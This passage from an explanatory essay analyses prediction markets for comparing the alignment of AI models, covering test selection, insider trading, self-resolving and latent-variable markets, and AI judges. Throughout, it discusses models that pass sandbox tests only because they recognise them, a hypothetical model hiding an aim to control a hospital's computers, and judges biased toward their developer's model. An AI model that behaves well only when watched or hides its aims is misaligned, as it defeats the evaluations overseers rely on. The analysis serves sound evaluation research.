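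American regulators have begun to treat such contracts differently. In March 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued guidance stressing that exchanges must make sure their contracts are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" (The Block, *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*). In June, it proposed rules that favour contracts on aggregate sports results, such as a final score, over contracts on one person's actions, according to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026). A contract on A and B depends heavily on what two companies decide to do, although it is not about sport.

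Changing the outcome can be good. If A's developer bought Yes and then made A more honest and more careful with other people's data, the market would have helped pay for alignment research, and only the holders of No would have lost. But the contract pays on a test result, which the developer can improve without improving the model.

### Choosing and training a model for the test

One way to do this is to test many versions and publish the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined this practice on Arena, which let some developers test versions privately and withdraw those that did badly. The study counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. Having more data from Arena's votes also makes it easier to learn what voters like. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data,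 while 83 open-weight models had shared about 30%.

Suppose Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and chance errors had moved each score by about 5 points in either direction. The top score would then have been about 10 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually correct this, but Kalshi and Polymarket settle on one day, when a lead of 4 points is enough to win.

Meta's highest-ranked Llama 4 entry was also an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version ranked far lower. Arena changed its policies afterward, but it disputed parts of the study and defended pre-release testing, saying it was open to every developer. The contracts' 2026 rules are stricter than earlier ones about which table counts and which entries are eligible, but they don't limit how many versions a company may try first.

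The same selection works on alignment tests. Suppose a model's true rate of using material from outside its sandbox is 3.3%, the figure for Opus 5.5. If its developer tested ten equally good versions on 1,800 scenarios each, with independent chance errors, the lowest measured rate would average about 2.7%. That is lower than Mythos 5.2's 3.1%, even though none of the ten versions is better than the original model.

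Training for the test can have a much larger effect than selection, and this is where alignment differs most from capability. A model that practises on problems like LiveBench's may do worse on other code than on the benchmark. But it still has to solve the problems to get the score, and customers soon notice if their own programs don't run. A model that practises on sandboxes could learn to leave other people's credentials alone in general, or only when the situation looks like a test. Training on the test score rewards both equally, and the customer may see no difference for a long time.

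Suppose a contract pays $1 if model B passes a sandbox test, and traders give B a 50% chance of having good aims. Before training on similar sandboxes, a model with good aims passes 95% of the time and one that aims to control the hospital's computers passes 40% of the time. The contract is worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 67.5 cents. After the training, the pass rates are 99% and 95%, so the contract is worth 97 cents. The price has risen by almost 30 cents, but the chance that B has good aims is still 50%.

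The result has also become less informative. Before the training, a pass would have raised the probability of good aims from 50% to 70%, but now a pass raises it only to 51%. The hospital would see a more confident market and a better score, but would learn almost nothing about the AI's aims from either.

The example assumes that the training doesn't change B's aims, which may be too pessimistic. Training on respect for boundaries, which may have helped the newer Claude models on Siren, could well change how a model behaves elsewhere. If so, B is also more likely to have good aims. But a better score on the practice sandboxes doesn't measure how much of the gain carries over to other settings.

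### Trading on inside knowledge

Unlike manipulation, insider trading makes the price more accurate when the insider only trades on what she knows. Astral Codex Ten argues that it is bad for other traders and good for people who want information. The hospital would benefit if an employee who had seen the next model's sandbox results bought Yes before the hospital signed a contract for the current model.

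Something like this happened on Manifold in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of several leading AI companies had agreed to sign it. On 20 May, a user who knew about it opened a market on whether a well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders without inside knowledge quickly pushed the price down to 10%. Several people who had seen or heard of the statement bought Yes, and by the morning of its release on 30 May the price was 59%.

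The market gave outsiders a weaker warning than the insiders could have given. A few insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying contracts cheaply. Some flooded the comments with jokes, which persuaded other users that the high price was a joke too. Insiders who want to profit eventually have to reveal what they know, but they have good reason to do it slowly.

The leak also created a problem for the center, which asked for the market to be taken down because the press could have picked up the news before all the signatures and the press release were ready. An AI company could object on similar grounds to a market that revealed an unfinished safety test or an unfixed weakness in a model.

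Real money makes the incentive stronger. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket trader called AlphaRaccoon, who correctly answered 22 of 23 questions about the year's most popular Google searches and made $1 million. It concludes that the trader must work at Google, but the account is anonymous and nobody has proved this. The public got little of use from these questions, since Google was going to publish the answers anyway.

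Kalshi's rules forbid this kind of trading. Solflare's copy of the contract on the best AI at the end of 2026 bars trading by employees of the "source agencies" (here, Arena) and by anyone who holds material nonpublic information. The second rule would cover an Anthropic engineer who knew how an unreleased model performed.

Such rules depend on enforcement. Responsible Statecraft's article on Myrnohrad includes a quote calling the legal consequences of insider trading on prediction markets "virtually non-existent". In 2026, PYMNTS reported a rise in bets that seemed to rely on non-public information and said that Kalshi planned to require more disclosure from some of its users.

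Hanson suggests labeling the trades of groups with a special interest instead of banning them, which he argues makes prices more accurate. Traders would then know that an order came from A's developer and could decide whether it reflected knowledge or marketing.

A label works less well when the insider also has influence. An engineer who has bought Yes on her company's next model has a reason to argue for releasing the version that did best on the named test. If she has bought No, she gains from a delay or a bad score. Banning Arena's staff from trading removes that conflict for the people who run the leaderboard, but engineers who choose which version to submit can still have it, even before they know how any version will score.

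## Paying traders when no one can verify the answer

Bribing a judge or editing a map is profitable only if the contract depends on that judge or map, and some mechanisms use neither. A self-resolving market compares each trader's forecast with a later trader's, so nobody has to find out whether AI system A is more aligned than system B. A latent-variable market pays out based on several published results and lets traders bet on what those results have in common.

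### Paying by the closing price

The simplest self-resolving market pays holders of Yes contracts the closing price. If the contract on A and B closes at 80 cents, each Yes contract pays 80 cents and each No contract pays 20.

Nothing makes that price reflect how aligned the models are. In an ordinary market, a trader who knows that A is more aligned can buy Yes at 20 cents, ignore later prices, and collect $1 when a competent judge rules. Here, if the price stays at 20 cents, she only gets her money back, even though she is right. As in Keynes's beauty contest, traders profit by predicting each other, and no judge ever rules on the answer. If everyone expects a price to last, nobody has a reason to trade against it, so 20 cents is as stable as 80.

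The last trader can also choose the answer. Suppose an automated market maker using Hanson's standard formula quotes 50 cents for Yes, and just before the close someone buys Yes until the price reaches 80 cents. She pays an average of about 66 cents per contract and collects 80. She would have made the same profit by buying No until the price of Yes fell to 20 cents.

Closing the market at a random moment makes manipulating the price riskier, because other traders may reverse the change before the market ends. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) argues that such a market could work. Traders need something to coordinate on, and the only thing they can all see is the question, so they will probably answer it at face value. The paper compares this to the stock market, where prices often follow companies' fundamentals even though there is no final day when a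 share's true worth is revealed. The comparison overstates the case, because a share also entitles its owner to part of the company's profits.

One experiment compared self-resolving markets with ordinary ones, using six people over ten rounds. In each round, three people traded on each type of market, and both groups estimated the share of black balls in the same virtual urn from five random draws. The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Nearly all of the difference came from one round, in which the urn was 28% black and the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that round, the errors were 0.013 and 0.014.

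The self-resolving markets did about as well, at least with six people and no manipulators. But they were estimating the share of black balls in an urn, which has only one meaning. Traders who take "more aligned" at face value would still have to guess which of its senses the others had in mind.

### Scoring traders against the last report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the closing price with a sequence of forecasts:

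1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and then gives her own probability that A is more aligned.
2. After every report, the market stops with a fixed probability α, so nobody knows in advance which report will be the last.
3. The last *k* traders, including the final one, receive a flat fee.
4. Each earlier trader receives a score for how much her report improved on the previous one, taking the final report as the standard.

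If *q* is her report, *q*₀ the one before it and *r* the final one, her score is

*r* ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀))

Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7, and each point is worth $100. If the final report is 0.8, she earns 0.167 points, or $16.70. If it is 0.5, she loses 0.087 points, or $8.70.

A trader does best by reporting the value she expects the final report to have on average. If her estimate is 0.7 and later traders use her report sensibly, that average is 0.7. The final report may well be 0.9 or 0.5, but if she had reason to expect it to average more than 0.7, she should already have raised her estimate.

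The sponsor's cost is limited because each trader gets paid only for improving on the one before. If the first forecast is 0.5, the scores cannot total more than ln 2, or about 0.69 points. At $1,000 a point, the sponsor risks $693 plus the flat fees. Srinivasan and colleagues also considered scoring each trader against the trader a fixed number of places later, which would pay people sooner. But traders could then take turns reporting 0 and 1, each contradicting the previous trader and agreeing with the later one she is scored against, and collect unlimited amounts.

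The flat fee exists because a trader near the end could otherwise profit by misleading whoever comes last. In the paper's example, the forecast is 0.5, and a trader's private evidence will move her to either 0.49 or 0.99. She gets the evidence for 0.49 but reports 0.99. The next trader knows almost nothing, believes her, and also reports about 0.99. If that is the final report, she earns about 0.64 points, while honestly reporting 0.49 would have earned her almost nothing.

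The lie matters less if many informed traders come after her, since their evidence gradually outweighs it. If each has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, 45 later traders are enough, by the paper's formula, to guarantee that her expected influence on the final report stays below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, the same guarantee takes 461 traders. The average Manifold market in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment had 27.

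Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough later traders, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. There are other equilibria, such as everyone repeating the same number, but then all the scored traders except the first would earn nothing, which makes this an unattractive way to cheat.

Traders can earn much more by all answering a different question. The proof applies to any yes-or-no question they share, and the scoring rule doesn't depend on the market's title. Suppose they all read "more aligned" as "more capable", which is easier to find out. If the final report on capability is 0.95, the scored traders can share up to 0.49 points. If they forecast alignment instead and the final report is 0.6, they can share only 0.02, so forecasting capability could earn them up to 25 times as much.

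### Do traders in alignment fit the assumptions?

The proof assumes that traders start with the same beliefs about how likely each model is to be aligned and what each piece of evidence would imply. This is reasonable for bets on a coin or an urn, but people who study AI disagree about what a good test result means. One trader may see a low rate of sandbox misuse as a sign of good aims, while another sees it as a sign that the model recognised the test. If one of them raises the forecast by ten points, a third trader can't infer the evidence behind the change unless she knows which view that person holds.

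The traders must also be rational and risk-neutral, and know that all the others are too. A risk-averse trader may prefer to repeat the previous report, which guarantees a score of zero. Srinivasan and colleagues list risk aversion as a subject for further work.

The assumption that fits alignment worst is that traders' evidence is independent given the truth. Most traders would read the same system cards. Suppose a card's results are twice as likely if A is more aligned than if B is. Starting from even odds, one reader should move to 2 to 1, or 67%, in favor of A. If five people read the card and each treats the earlier reports as new evidence, they double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, or 97%. They are then paid for this mistake because the final report contains it too.

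More careful traders would realise that they had all read the same card, and would stop at 67%. But then the later traders would add almost no evidence of their own, and having many of them would no longer protect the market against a trader who misleads the rest. People who use the models for different kinds of work do have separate evidence, so a market among hospital staff might come closer to meeting the assumption than one among researchers.

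The proof also requires that the evidence bear on some fact, even if nobody ever observes it. B's hidden aims are such a fact, but the ranking of two models is not when each scores better on different measures, because the ranking then depends on how the measures are weighted.

### Manipulators and better-informed successors

Random stopping limits a manipulator's influence. If *M* of a market's *N* traders push in the same direction, the chance that one of them trades last is *M*/*N*. For example, five employees of A's developer among 50 traders have a 10% chance of setting the final report. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the last trader "extremely powerful" and describes random stopping as the clever trick that protects the market.

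The protection is incomplete, because honest traders earn money by predicting the final report. Suppose an honest last trader would report 60% and the developer's employees would report 99%. The expected final report is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 99%, or about 64%. Traders who know about the employees should therefore report 64%, so the forecast is four points too high even if no employee comes last. The developer can raise the forecast further by opening more accounts, and another 40 would give it half the places in the queue. *Carroll Mechanisms* suggests that it would be tricky to run the scheme without controlling who takes part.

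The scheme is most useful when later traders are likely to know more than earlier ones, but not enough to settle the question. Before AISI's July test, a trader comparing Mythos 5 with another model might have relied on its system card. A later trader would also have known how Mythos 5 behaved in the test. Paying the first trader according to the later trader's forecast gives her a reason to look for problems that will come out later. If no evidence about B's aims is likely to emerge, the last trader will know no more than the first, and there is nothing to gain by predicting her report. An ordinary contract is simpler and safer for questions that a published figure will answer.

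Random checks by a panel, as in Van Nostrand's experiment, would give the market a basis for paying traders that doesn't depend on their own trades. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that even a small chance of a check makes honesty the best strategy for traders if their pay depends only on the check.

Mixing such checks with scoring against the last report gives traders a weaker incentive to predict the panel's ruling. Suppose traders believe that the panel has a 40% chance of ruling for A, but they expect a final report of 90%. If there is a 5% chance that the panel's ruling replaces the final report, a trader's best report is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 90%, or 87.5%. If traders expect everyone to work this out, their best report falls to about 85%. Repeating this reasoning moves the best report towards 40%, the only forecast that is still a trader's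 best report when everyone else is expected to make it too. People took only a few steps of this kind in Nagel's guessing game, and three steps here would leave the forecast at about 83%.

### Experiments with peer-based scoring

Srinivasan and colleagues' scheme is a form of peer prediction, which rewards people by comparing their answers with other people's. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this general type and concluded that the evidence for them is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Most of the mechanisms are so complicated that participants don't understand how their answers affect their pay.

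The worst result came from an experiment by Gao and colleagues in 2014. Players received a simple signal and earned money according to how their reports compared with another player's. Over many rounds, they learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. A control group paid a fixed amount reported more honestly. Lehmann points out that the game made collusion unusually easy and telling the truth took no effort. Fixed pay would probably do worse if traders had to spend a week testing two models before reporting.

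An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee supports that guess. Participants had to identify which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to get more evidence, which improved their guesses. People betting on the actual answer did the most extra work, followed by those betting on other people's answers, and then those on fixed pay.

The most encouraging result comes from Karger and colleagues, who gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks in 2021. Some were paid for matching the predictions of "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. This group was about as accurate as those paid for matching the real outcomes, and significantly more accurate than those whose pay did not depend on their answers. But the superforecasters had built their record on questions whose answers later became known, and nobody has a comparable record of judging which AI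 models have good aims.

Lehmann also describes two larger experiments on markets that pay by the closing price. In one, from 2020, Ahlstrom-Vij again found self-resolving markets as accurate as ordinary ones at estimating the contents of an urn. But few participants passed a test on the rules, so many may have traded as if in an ordinary market. In the other, from 2012, Slamka and colleagues compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market among 78 people. The self-resolving markets were slightly less accurate, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

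Neither experiment used Srinivasan and colleagues' scoring rule. They describe empirical tests of their mechanism as the most important next step.

### Paying for evidence instead of agreement

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market on evidence that the traders submit, instead of on the last trader's opinion. Its running example is which language model is better at a given task. People can bet, submit test questions with answers, or both. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, it calculates the share that each model answered correctly and picks a winner by a weighted lottery. Each model's weight is *e*^(share/τ), where τ is a "temperature" that the designer chooses.

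If A passes 80% of the tests and B passes 70%, A wins the lottery 73% of the time when τ is 0.1 and 52.5% of the time when τ is 1. Raising the temperature τ reduces what traders gain by holding back evidence that hurts their side, but it also makes the price less informative. When τ is 1, A would win only 73% of the time even if it passed every test and B failed every one, so the price would be about as compressed as with a poor judge.

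In *Markets That Explain Themselves*, the AI company Gensyn, where some of the authors work, responds that the lottery only determines who gets paid, and that readers should get their answer from the evidence. On this view, the market is mainly a way to pay people for writing good tests. A nurse who found a question on which A flatters a patient and B doesn't could earn money for it without placing a bet, and she would earn most while the market was undecided.

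For alignment, it is hard to decide which evidence to count. A's developer could submit hundreds of genuine tests that A passes. Hossain and colleagues let the market's designer define the quality of evidence, so the rules could reject near-duplicates, but someone would still have to decide how many tests of flattery should count as much as one test of sandbox misuse. Hossain and colleagues propose having an AI model check each submission and letting traders stake money on disputes. They decided against peer prediction because its guarantees don't carry over when the people checking the evidence can also bet.

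Traders would also have to find a test that the two models answer differently. If A and B give identical answers because B is hiding its aims, every submission supports both equally.

### Betting on what several results share

A market can also use existing tests without letting any one of them decide the answer. The LessWrong author tailcalled proposed such a design in *Latent variables for prediction markets*. Suppose someone wants to know when AI will code better than people. No single event would settle this, but several would be relevant: a benchmark result, a win in a programming competition, a declaration by a respected computer scientist, or a 50% fall in the number of human software engineers. Separate contracts on these events would give the probability of each, but would not show whether the events are likely to happen together.

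tailcalled adds a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects all of the observed ones, which are called indicators. If *Y* is the latent variable and *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the indicators, the probability of any combination of results is

P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = ∫ P(*Y*) ∏ᵢ P(*X*ᵢ | *Y*) d*Y*

The product means that the indicators are independent once *Y* is fixed, so any correlation between them comes from *Y*. The integral averages over all possible values of *Y*.

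tailcalled built a demonstration using item response theory, which researchers also use to analyse exams. *Y* follows a bell curve, and the chance that indicator *i* resolves Yes when *Y* has the value *y* is

P(*X*ᵢ = Yes | *Y* = *y*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a*ᵢ*y* + *b*ᵢ)))

Here *b*ᵢ sets how likely a Yes is overall, and *a*ᵢ sets how strongly the result depends on *Y*. With *b*ᵢ = 0 and *a*ᵢ = 1.5, the chance of a Yes is 82% when *y* is 1 and 18% when it is −1. With *a*ᵢ = 0.2, the chances are 55% and 45%, so the result reveals very little about *Y*.

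Traders can bet on *Y* by shifting or narrowing its bell curve, or on an indicator's link to *Y* by changing *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. Once all the indicators have resolved, traders can be scored without anyone observing *Y*. Each trader's score is the logarithm of the probability her version of the market gave to the actual results, minus the logarithm of the probability the previous version gave them.

### An example with four tests

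The arithmetic for models A and B is easier if *Y* has only two values. Suppose traders think the two models are equally likely to be ahead on the shared factor and expect the following results.

| B does better than A on | Chance if B is ahead on *Y* | Chance if A is ahead on *Y* | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding misuse in a sandbox | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Kindness on EigenBench | 70% | 40% | 55% |
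| Safety Score on Spiral-Bench | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Admitting that it cheated | 80% | 30% | 55% |

If B is ahead on *Y*, it wins all four comparisons with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 35%. If A is ahead, B wins all four 1.4% of the time. The average is 18%, compared with 10% if the four results were unrelated.

A trader raises the probability that B is ahead from 50% to 70%. She gains 0.31 points if B wins all four comparisons, loses 0.50 if B loses all four, and loses 0.06 if B wins the first two and loses the others. If a perfect judge had announced the value of *Y*, she would have gained 0.34 or lost 0.51, which is close to what she gets when all four comparisons agree.

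Other traders can contribute what they know about the tests. Someone who believes that Spiral-Bench's three AI graders are biased towards models from their own families could set the benchmark's two conditional probabilities closer together, so that its result counts for less. She would not need an opinion on which model is better.

If traders drove all the links towards zero, they would be predicting that the tests have little in common, and there would be no point in asking which model is more aligned "overall" on these measures. tailcalled makes the same point about coding, where weakly correlated indicators suggest a poor concept or bad resolution criteria. Twenty pairs of models would provide much better evidence of whether the tests are related than one pair, since each test has only one result per pair.

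### When every test has the same flaw

tailcalled explained in the comments on the Manifold question *Will Manifold Markets have built-in support for reflective latent variables by 2025?* that *Y* means "whatever correlations the Xs have in common". *Y*'s title does not define it, so the market on A and B would work the same way if *Y* were called "more capable" or "more polite", or had no title.

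This is harmless if alignment is the only thing that affects the results of all the tests and each test's errors are unrelated to the others'. The signal-to-noise ratio then grows roughly with the square root of the number of indicators, by tailcalled's calculation. But evaluation awareness could improve a model's results on all four tests at once. The shared factor would then be how aligned the model appears when it suspects it is being tested.

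Suppose there is a 25% chance that B has better aims than A, a 25% chance that B is only better at recognising tests, and a 50% chance that neither is true. Either of the first two would put B ahead on *Y*, so the contract on *Y* starts at 50 cents. B then wins all four comparisons, and the price rises to 96 cents. The chance that B has better aims rises only to 48%, because being better at recognising tests would explain the results equally well. A hundred more tests of the same kind could bring the price to almost $1, but they could not raise that chance above 50%.

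An engineer who knew that B did well on tests only because it recognised them would make money by betting on B. Srinivasan and colleagues' market has a similar weakness, because the last trader will have seen the same good test results as everyone else.

The obvious remedy is to add an indicator that evaluation awareness doesn't improve, such as the number of serious incidents in ordinary use. Suppose B has an 80% chance of doing better than A on this measure if it has better aims, and a 30% chance in the other two cases. If B also does better here, the chance that it has better aims rises from 48% to 71%.

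But the price of *Y* would rise only from 96 cents to 98. Traders expect B to win the new comparison 55% of the time if it is ahead on *Y* and 30% of the time if it isn't, so they consider incidents a weaker indicator than sandbox misuse. They give the most weight to the tests that agree with each other, and treat the one that reveals something about B's aims as mostly noise.

A market with two latent variables could separate an AI's aims from its skill at recognising tests. tailcalled would like platforms to allow this, but knows of no convenient way for people to trade on several factors at once. Someone would also have to decide which factor to call alignment, because the correlations alone would not determine that.

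### Why no platform has built one

Sceptical readers of the proposal expected most of the useful information to come from people betting directly on the latent variable, with the model adding little. The reply is that the model is mainly needed to score those bets when *Y* has no objective definition. Others suggested running ordinary contracts on the indicators and fitting a statistical model to the prices afterwards. That would be simpler, but the prices of separate contracts don't show how traders think the indicators are correlated.

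Complexity may be the bigger obstacle. A favourable review of the post noted that such markets would take more effort to trade, and that many dull questions on Metaculus attract only a few dozen predictions. Traders might also struggle to sell a position before the market resolves. tailcalled offered up to $10,000 for help implementing the idea, but later became less enthusiastic and came to doubt the value of eliciting forecasts at all.

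No major platform seems to have adopted latent-variable markets. Manifold's traders put the chance of built-in support by the start of 2025 at 13% shortly before the question closed.

A platform could get part of the benefit without new software. It could list ordinary contracts on the four comparisons between A and B, plus a fifth that pays only if B wins all four. With the probabilities above, the fifth contract should trade at 18 cents if traders expect the tests to agree as much as the table implies, and at 10 cents if they think the results are unrelated. The hospital would learn whether the four tests are likely to agree, but not whether they would agree for the right reason.

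## How to write a contract on alignment

A platform listing any of these contracts would still have to define a win for A. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which tests betting by AI models, had to leave out a Kalshi market on April's top AI model because the published rule was incomplete. The contract paid out if claude-opus-4-6-thinking was the "top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. on 30 April, but the rule didn't name a leaderboard.

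An exact rule can also pay the wrong people. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end. The contract relied on the website of the government's personnel office. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office didn't update its site until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

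### Seven substitutes for "more aligned"

| Strategy | What it makes precise | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Count one named behaviour | The event traders bet on | Every other part of alignment |
| Use a fixed panel with a published marking guide | Who decides, and on what evidence | Certainty about how they will weigh it |
| Draw test scenarios after trading closes | That nobody could prepare for those scenarios | Traders' chance to study the test |
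| Investigate a random few contracts thoroughly | The rulings that decide payment | Most of the reward for being right |
| Wait for evidence from real use | Conduct outside tests | Quick payment |
| Pay according to the size of the gap | How far ahead one model is | A price that is a probability |
| List separate contracts on separate traits | Which trait each price is about | A single answer |

An example from Metaculus replaces the question "When will the United States collapse?" with one about the country's score in the 2050 edition of *Freedom in the World*, a report on political rights and civil liberties. Forecasters then know what they are predicting, but a country can score badly for decades without collapsing.

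A contract resolved by a panel can stay closer to the original question. In *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, Gooen (2018) suggested having people forecast the results of intensive evaluations, such as those of research papers marked against specific criteria or of important actions by AI systems. The experiment with Van Nostrand tried a similar idea, with her as the only evaluator. Its companion report, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, estimates that a dollar spent on the better group of forecasters achieved about 72% as much as a dollar paid to her directly.

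The companion report suggests using several evaluators and publishing their rubrics, so that outsiders have more reason to trust the verdicts. But it warns against replacing judgement with rules entirely, since judges are there to capture what rules can't. Some of its authors had also set up an AI Forecasting Resolution Council to settle questions about AI in this way. For models A and B, the panel should read transcripts with the models' names removed. A strict panel has little effect on the comparison if it marks both models down equally.

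Drawing the scenarios late makes it harder to prepare a system for them. Gensyn argues that any fixed test soon stops being useful, because models improve until it can't tell them apart and its questions leak into training data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* asks entrants to predict how AI systems will do on items nobody has tested them on, which is what traders would have to do. The contest has no market, but it should show how well people can predict from partial results. Traders would need some examples, so an evaluator could publish 200 scenarios and keep the rest secret.

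In *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed using random investigation to moderate social media. People would bet on whether a moderator would reject a post. The moderator might check fewer than one post in 10,000, and people who had bet on the rest would get their money back. Several readers built prototypes, and one ran a version on a Reddit forum. That developer worried that hardly anyone would bet in favour of obvious spam, so people who reported it would win nothing.

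Buterin recommended the scheme only for clear cases such as spam and scams, and warned that Doug could trade on his own verdicts. Alignment is not a clear case, though the experiment with Van Nostrand suggests that forecasters can handle harder claims. As with Yudkowsky's market, people also have less incentive to trade because they will probably just get a refund. If a foundation investigates 5% of its contracts and refunds the rest, an expected gain of 15 cents on a 55-cent contract shrinks to 0.75 cents. The same 55 cents would earn 0.69 cents in three months at 5% annual interest, so few people would trade without a subsidy.

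*Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* gives an example of delayed resolution, in which a trusted judge estimates years later how much a policy added to GDP. A contract on A and B could likewise wait for a year of incident reports and audited records, which might reveal what B does once it has more access to the hospital's computers. The hospital could use the price immediately, but traders would wait a year for their money. If A went off sale after four months, the judge would have little evidence to use. Nobody seems to have tried delayed resolution with AI models.

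Basing the payout on the gap between two systems' scores removes the sudden jump between winning and losing. Suppose a contract pays 50 cents plus 10 cents for each percentage point by which B's rate of misbehaviour exceeds A's, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of $1. If the rates were 3.1% for A and 3.3% for B, it would pay 52 cents. Someone who tampered with the results to move the gap by 0.2 points would gain 2 cents per contract, compared with as much as $1 if the payout depended only on which system misbehaved less. But a price of 60 cents could mean that traders are sure A will lead by one point, or that they see a 60% chance that A will lead by at least five points and a 40% chance that B will.

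Adding a contract to a market can reveal information that traders would otherwise keep to themselves. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) describes a presidential election in which one trader knows whether a candidate will win Iowa, and another knows only whether the Iowa result will match the national one. Together they could work out whether the candidate will win, but each alone puts the chance at 50%, so neither trades and the price stays at 50 cents. If the market adds a contract on Iowa, the first trader moves its price, and the second can use that price to trade on the election.

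The same could happen if a tester knew which model would win in a sandbox and a researcher knew only whether the sandbox winner would be the better model overall. Chen and colleagues also show that guaranteeing a fully informative market can take an impractical number of contracts. A platform would probably have to settle for contracts on four or five traits that enough people want to trade.

### AI judges

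Experts are slow and expensive, whereas an AI model could apply their rubric in minutes. In the a16z crypto article, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes that each contract specify the exact model, prompt and information sources that will settle it. The platform would record these on a blockchain when trading opens, so that nobody could change them. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but argues that it only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its known tendencies.

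A predictable judge helps traders more than readers, who still learn little from the price if the judge can't tell true claims from false ones. If the judge is public, A's developer could also run it on thousands of A's answers and train A to get favorable verdicts. The platform can prevent this by fixing the versions of A and B before it names the judge.

Kota tested AI judges on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same web sources (up to ten per question), and each answered Yes or No with a confidence level. When the models answered separately and Kota weighted their votes by confidence, the verdict matched Kalshi's in 83.4% of cases. The DeepSeek model alone matched it in 82.4%, so adding the other two judges produced only 12 more matches. Always answering No would have matched 59%.

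If the three judges had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But they tended to make the same errors. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. One question was whether the first budget bill of its kind to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, America's health programme for people on low incomes. Kalshi had resolved it Yes, and the sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three judges answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

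In a second design, the judges read one another's reasoning before voting again, and accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota attributes this to judges who had been right being persuaded by confident but mistaken arguments. The figures don't support this well, because the judges changed only 88 individual answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Even before any debate, their unanimous first-round verdicts were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the first design. A difference in the prompts or elsewhere in the setup seems a likelier cause.

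Kota suggests settling a question automatically when all three judges agree and are highly confident, and sending the rest to people. The judges met that standard on 563 questions, or 47% of the total, and were right on 97.9% of them. When they split two to one, their combined verdict was right only 58% of the time. The cut-off for high confidence came from the same questions, so the accuracy might be lower on new ones.

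Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that about 96% of the forecasting questions their system wrote were unambiguous. Their AI agents resolved questions with about 95% accuracy.

All these tests cover events that usually leave a public record. Kota's judges were 93% accurate on sports questions but only 58% accurate on questions about companies, the lowest figure for any category with at least 20 questions. A judge of alignment might have to decide from a transcript whether an answer was dishonest, and no news report will later confirm the ruling. Accuracy on Kalshi's questions is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on transcripts.

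### When the judge and the model share a developer

A judge's errors do the most harm when they favour one side. Suppose A and B each misbehave in 4% of scenarios, and the judge comes from A's developer. It misses 10% of B's misbehaviour but 30% of A's, perhaps because it finds A's explanations convincing. The measured rates are then 2.8% for A and 3.6% for B.

A larger test makes this worse. Even though the models are equally good, A would come out ahead about 85% of the time with 1,000 scenarios per model, and almost every time with 10,000.

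The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a third developer, although Kota's results suggest that models from different companies share many errors. *AutoEval Done Right* describes another remedy, in which people mark a small sample and a statistical method uses their answers to correct the AI's marks on the rest. Suppose people find misbehaviour in 4.0% of a random 1,000 of A's transcripts, and the judge finds it in 2.8% of the same transcripts. Adding the 1.2-point difference to the judge's overall rate for A corrects the bias.

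That correction has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way. It is precise enough to detect a judge that misses half of A's misbehaviour, but not to tell a rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3%. Like the correction for a judge's known error rates, this one assumes that people can mark the transcripts correctly.

### How many scenarios a comparison needs

Even with a perfect judge, chance can decide a close contest. Researchers often plan a test so that two equally good models appear different only 5% of the time (the significance level), and a real difference shows up 80% of the time (the power). If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation gives the number of scenarios needed per model:

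*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The rates in the table, except 4.1%, come from Anthropic's sandbox tests.

| True rates | Gap in percentage points | Scenarios per model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% and 3.3% | 0.2 | about 121,000 |
| 3.1% and 4.1% | 1.0 | about 5,400 |
| 3.3% and 5.1% | 1.8 | about 1,900 |
| 3.3% and 39% | 35.7 | about 17 |

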